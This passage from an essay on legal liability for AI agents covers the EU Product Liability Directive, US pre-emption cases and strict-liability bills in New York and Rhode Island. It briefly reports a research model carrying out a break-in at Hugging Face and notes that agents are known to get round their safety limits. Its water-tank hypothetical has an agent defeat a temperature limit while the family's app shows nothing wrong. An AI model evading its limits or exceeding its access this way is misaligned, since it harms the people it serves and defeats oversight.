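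For a few devices, whether a claim can go ahead may depend on whether the manufacturer departed from its approved plan. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that devices that have passed FDA's most demanding review are protected from most claims under state law, but not from claims that the manufacturer broke a matching federal requirement. A departure from an approved plan might count as such a breach. Only 21 of the 1,614 AI device authorisations up to June 2026 came through that review, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. About 96% came through the route based on equivalence to an older device, and *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) does not block most claims over such devices.

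## The EU Product Liability Directive: liability without proof of fault

Under the European Union's new directive on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a court judges the product rather than the manufacturer's conduct, which it would judge in a negligence claim. The directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. (The original text read "after" that date, but the EU corrected it in May 2026.) Member states must change their own laws to implement the directive, and in most respects they may not be stricter or more lenient than its text.

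### Software that keeps learning

The 1985 directive already made manufacturers strictly liable for defective goods, but it was uncertain whether software counted as a product. The new directive counts software as a product, even if it runs only on the developer's servers. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that sells somebody else's agent under its own name. If a developer's model is a defective component of another company's product, the victim can claim against both companies. Free, open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. This exemption may cover OpenClaw, the program that ran MJ Rathbun.

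A product is defective if it is less safe than the public at large is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must take into account how a product's ability to keep learning after its release affects its safety. One of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, adds that a company that builds a product that can start behaving in unexpected ways should still have to pay for the harm this behaviour causes. This is close to Abungu's view that developers choose to make their agents unpredictable and should answer for that choice.

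However, recitals only guide how courts read the articles, and under the articles the claimant must still prove a defect. It is unclear how safe the public may expect a general-purpose agent to be. A court could compare it with a careful person, with other agents, or with ordinary software that does the same thing every time. An agent that causes half as many accidents as people do might be safe enough when compared with a careful person but not when compared with ordinary software.

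The directive also changes liability for defects that arise after the sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose later, for example because the owner left a ladder out in the rain. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software within its control, including updates and missing safety updates. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, even if it doesn't. The maker of Matthias's learning lift would therefore remain liable for what the lift learned, as long as it could still update the software.

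A manufacturer might try to regain the defence by cutting off its own access to the product, which would be bad for safety. The victim could reply that the product was defective from the start because the manufacturer sold a learning program without safe limits.

If a product's learning amounts to a "substantial modification", the recitals treat the modified product as newly released on the day of the change, and the ten-year limit on claims starts again. Where product safety rules set no other threshold, a change is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee it in the initial risk assessment and it alters or increases the danger. What the manufacturer wrote before the release can therefore matter years later, as with FDA's change control plans.

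### Evidence and presumptions

A person injured by an AI agent seldom has its logs. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose whatever relevant evidence it holds that is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the defendant to present technical material in a form that people can understand. If the defendant does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.

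The court must presume a defect in two other situations. The first is an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, such as a glass bottle exploding. The second is a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the risk that caused the harm. Such rules might include the AI Act's requirements for systems that keep learning. The second presumption also applies when a product lacks the logging the law requires, so a developer cannot improve its position in court by leaving it out.

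The court must also presume causation if the product was defective and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. For complicated products, if the claimant would still face excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link after disclosure, she need only show that it is likely. The directive does not specify how likely it must be. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

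### Who can claim, and for what

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. They can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property unless they used it exclusively for work, and for the loss of data they did not use for work. Purely economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not by themselves grounds for a claim, though other laws may cover them.

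PocketOS and Hugging Face therefore could not claim, because they are companies, and neither could motorists who paid too much for petrol. In Matthias's examples, the child the robot dog knocked over could claim, but the executive who lost money while waiting for the lift could not. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive's protection against injury with JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear the losses an AI agent causes.

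When a victim does qualify under the directive, a third party's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes her. If a court had applied this rule in *Benavides* and found the car defective, Tesla would have owed all of the compensation instead of 33%, and could then have tried to recover some of it from McGee under national law. However, the directive does not provide for punitive damages, which made up most of the Florida award. A victim's own carelessness can still reduce her compensation. Contracts cannot limit the manufacturer's liability to her, and national law cannot cap that liability.

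### Where foreseeability returns

To decide whether a product is defective, a court must consider its "reasonably foreseeable use". This includes some misuse, and the recitals give the examples of a machine operator who loses concentration and the foreseeable behaviour of children. A driver who reaches for his phone while the car steers itself is similar to the distracted operator. The manufacturer must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to connect to its own. It therefore has to anticipate what people and other devices will do, but it may be liable for its own product's behaviour even if it could not have anticipated that behaviour.

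The main exception is that a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is harder to establish than the hospital's defence in *Roe*, because courts must use the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, so a research paper the manufacturer had never heard of can defeat the defence. The relevant time is either when the product was released or while it remained within the manufacturer's control. The article does not specify which applies if scientists discover the problem after release but while the manufacturer still has control. The recital that explains the defence mentions only the period of control, so a manufacturer that still sends updates would be wise to keep up with the research.

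Whether the defence succeeds depends on how generally a court describes the defect. No scientist could have discovered in advance that one particular agent would pick up one particular habit, but researchers have known for years that a learning program could get round its safety limits. An English judge faced a similar choice under the 1985 directive in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Doctors knew that some donated blood carried hepatitis C but could not tell which bags were infected. The judge held that the defence was unavailable once the risk was known. A court that followed this reasoning would reject most claims that an agent's error was undiscoverable, and the defence would apply mainly to new kinds of danger.

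Member states may keep existing rules that exclude the defence, or add new ones for specific types of product if the public interest justifies them. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The same claim could therefore succeed in Finland but fail in Germany.

### The lukewarm water tank

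Suppose a company sells a household agent that runs the heating and learns to reduce energy bills without annoying the residents. The company programs the thermostat to keep the hot-water tank at or above 60°C, because Legionella bacteria multiply in lukewarm water. It tests the agent in 300 homes for a year and finds no problems.

Some months after buying the agent, a family connects the water heater to another company's smart plug. The agent learns to save money by switching off the plug for most of the day, and nobody complains, because the water is still warm enough for a shower. The tank settles at about 42°C. Without power, the thermostat keeps reporting its last reading of 60°C, so the family's app shows nothing wrong. A visiting grandmother catches Legionnaires' disease, a severe form of pneumonia.

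In negligence, she would have to persuade the court that a reasonable company would have foreseen this kind of harm and done more to prevent it. She could point out that agents are known to get round limits. She could also argue that 300 trouble-free homes rule out only a failure rate above about 1% a year, which could still mean a thousand dangerous tanks a year among the 100,000 agents sold. The company would reply that it had recognised the danger, set a limit and run a long trial. If the court decided that this was reasonable care, she would get nothing in negligence from the company, or from the family, who had done nothing wrong either.

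| | Negligence | The directive |
|---|---|---|
| The company's care | She must prove that it was inadequate | Does not matter |
| The agent's new habit | She must show that harm of this kind was foreseeable | She must show that the agent was less safe than the public may expect |
| The habit began after the sale | She must show that the company should have noticed or prevented it | No defence while the company can update the agent |
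| Whether the tank made her ill | She must prove it | The court presumes it if lukewarm tanks typically cause this illness |
| Scientific knowledge | What a reasonable company would have known | The most advanced knowledge accessible, and the company must prove that it was not enough |

Under the directive she would probably win. People are entitled to expect that a heating system won't breed dangerous bacteria, and connecting a smart plug is a foreseeable thing to do. The company could rebut the presumption of causation by showing that the strain of bacteria in her lungs differed from the one in the tank. It would struggle to use the scientific defence, because the danger of lukewarm tanks and agents' tendency to get round limits were both well known.

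If her son had ignored a warning in the app, the company would still owe her full compensation, though a court could reduce his compensation if he had also fallen ill. If the family ran a guest house and lost bookings because of the outbreak, the directive would not cover the lost income.

### The companion law that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission proposed a second directive in September 2022, for claims that still depend on fault, but later withdrew it. National law would still have defined fault, but courts could have ordered AI providers to produce evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed causation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The proposal might have helped claimants whom the product directive leaves out, such as companies harmed by an agent.

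The Commission announced in February 2025 that it intended to drop the AI Liability Directive and published the formal withdrawal on 6 October, as the Council of the European Union's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025) records. The reason it gave was "no foreseeable agreement" among governments. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the US vice president, JD Vance, had criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris just before the announcement, but that the proposal already had poor prospects. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different countries, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025).

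The agent incidents of 2026 revived the argument. Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law in a European Parliament debate that October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that people hold its manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Virkkunen takes a similar view of the risks from autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

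Van Sparrentak wants the new law to cover testing and development, where the product directive is weak. The research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in was never for sale, and a manufacturer is not liable for a product that it neither placed on the market nor put into service in the EU. The AI Act may lead to a fine in such a case, but that would not compensate the victim.

Most member states had not adopted the product directive about four months before the deadline of 9 December 2026. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress, according to Reed Smith. Finland and Sweden proposed a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for the presumptions, which the directive may not allow. According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, Northern Ireland must also adopt the directive,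 while the rest of the UK keeps its narrower law. If a member state misses the deadline, a victim there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. She would have to use the existing national law, which judges must read as consistently with the directive as they can, or sue the state for the delay.

### Two American bills

Lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island have proposed making AI developers strictly liable even if their systems are not defective. Much as Huberman suggests, both bills would hold a developer liable if its system did something that would be negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime if an adult human did it. The developer would have a defence if the system had met the standard of care that applies to people doing the same job.

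| | New York A8833 | Rhode Island H8052 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Any AI system |
| Developers covered | Whoever did the initial training | Also whoever fine-tuned an existing model |
| Who can claim | People who were not using the model | Anyone injured |
| Users and intermediaries | Must not have intended the conduct or been able reasonably to anticipate it | Must not have intended the conduct or caused it by negligence |
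| Defamation | Excluded | Excluded |

The difference in the fourth row matters when a deployer knows that its agent occasionally does something dangerous, takes every reasonable precaution, and the agent injures a passer-by anyway. Under the New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the developer would avoid strict liability because the deployer could have anticipated the conduct. The deployer would not be liable in negligence, because it had been careful, so the passer-by might get nothing. Under the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), the developer would have to pay.

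The New York wording would also have an odd effect when a developer tests its own model, because the developer is then the user too. If OpenAI could reasonably have anticipated the attack on Hugging Face, it would escape strict liability, and Hugging Face would have to sue for negligence.

Rhode Island's bill is weak in a different way because its defences would block every other kind of claim, including ordinary negligence. A developer that carelessly skipped its tests would be immune if its system behaved as well as a careful person would, so some victims could be worse off than under present law. The bill's defences also refer to "covered models" without defining the term, which is left over from an earlier version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025). That version applied only to models above a threshold of computing power and cost, which the new bill drops.

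Neither bill appears to have become law. The New York bill went to the Assembly's science and technology committee in June 2025, and LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A08833* listed no further action a year later. LegiPlex's *Rhode Island House Bill H8052* listed only the bill's introduction in February 2026.

### Arguments over strict liability

The oldest argument for strict liability is that it is fair. A company that profits from a risky product should pay for the injuries it causes, rather than leave victims to bear the costs. Strict liability addresses the part of Matthias's responsibility gap that matters most to victims, because they can receive compensation even if nobody deserves blame.

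Supporters also expect developers to make safer systems. Victoria Gu, a state senator who sponsored the 2025 version of the Rhode Island bill, argued that it would give developers a reason to take precautions, according to What's Up Newp (2025). Negligence law also gives them a reason, but only to take the precautions that a court would expect. In a hypothetical example, an agent injures 100 people a year at a cost of €200,000 each. Well-known precautions costing €3 million would prevent 60 of the injuries, and €2 million of research into making the agent more predictable would prevent another 20.

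A developer facing negligence claims would take the known precautions and then owe nothing for the other 40 injuries. The research would therefore save it no money unless a court was likely to find that skipping it was careless. A strictly liable developer would spend €2 million to save €4 million, if courts traced the injuries to a defect. This matters particularly for agents because there is not yet a settled list of precautions that work.

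The argument assumes that developers can make their systems more predictable. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, thinks people underestimate their ability to do so when they describe AI as autonomous and unpredictable. She takes no side between fault and strict liability, but her point weakens the objection that strict liability would hold developers liable for harm they cannot influence.

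That objection is stronger when a developer's customers adapt its model. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), which opposes H8052, says the original developer has little or no visibility into or control over how others use its model. This is a fair objection for a model that thousands of firms build into their own products, but a weaker one for a household agent that its maker can update every week. Strict liability also raises prices. If an agent is safer than the person or machine it replaces, a higher price may keep some customers from switching to it.

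Developers can insure themselves against injuries that happen independently of one another. Suppose a million homes have an agent, and each home has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of an injury costing €500,000. An insurer can expect about ten injuries a year, or €5 million in claims, and the chance of more than twenty is under 0.2%. Now suppose the danger comes from a single faulty update, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being released in any year and would cause an injury in each of 10,000 homes. The average is still ten injuries a year, but claims would total €5 billion in the year the update was released.

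Many insurers would refuse such a risk or limit their cover. The directive allows no cap on liability to victims, so the manufacturer would have to pay the rest and might go bankrupt before doing so. Member states may set up compensation funds for victims left unpaid. The Commission must report by December 2030 on whether companies can still get product liability insurance.

Strict liability for developers may also make users less careful. An owner has less reason to read the manufacturer's warnings if she knows that the manufacturer will compensate any visitor her agent hurts. The manufacturer may be able to recover money from a careless owner under national law, but trying to do so will seldom be worthwhile if she has little money and no insurance.

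The American bills try to preserve the incentive by releasing the developer from strict liability when the user was at fault or, in New York, could have anticipated the harm. A New York developer might exploit this by warning users about everything its model could conceivably do and arguing that they should have anticipated the harm. That would not work under the directive, whose recitals rule out avoiding liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect.
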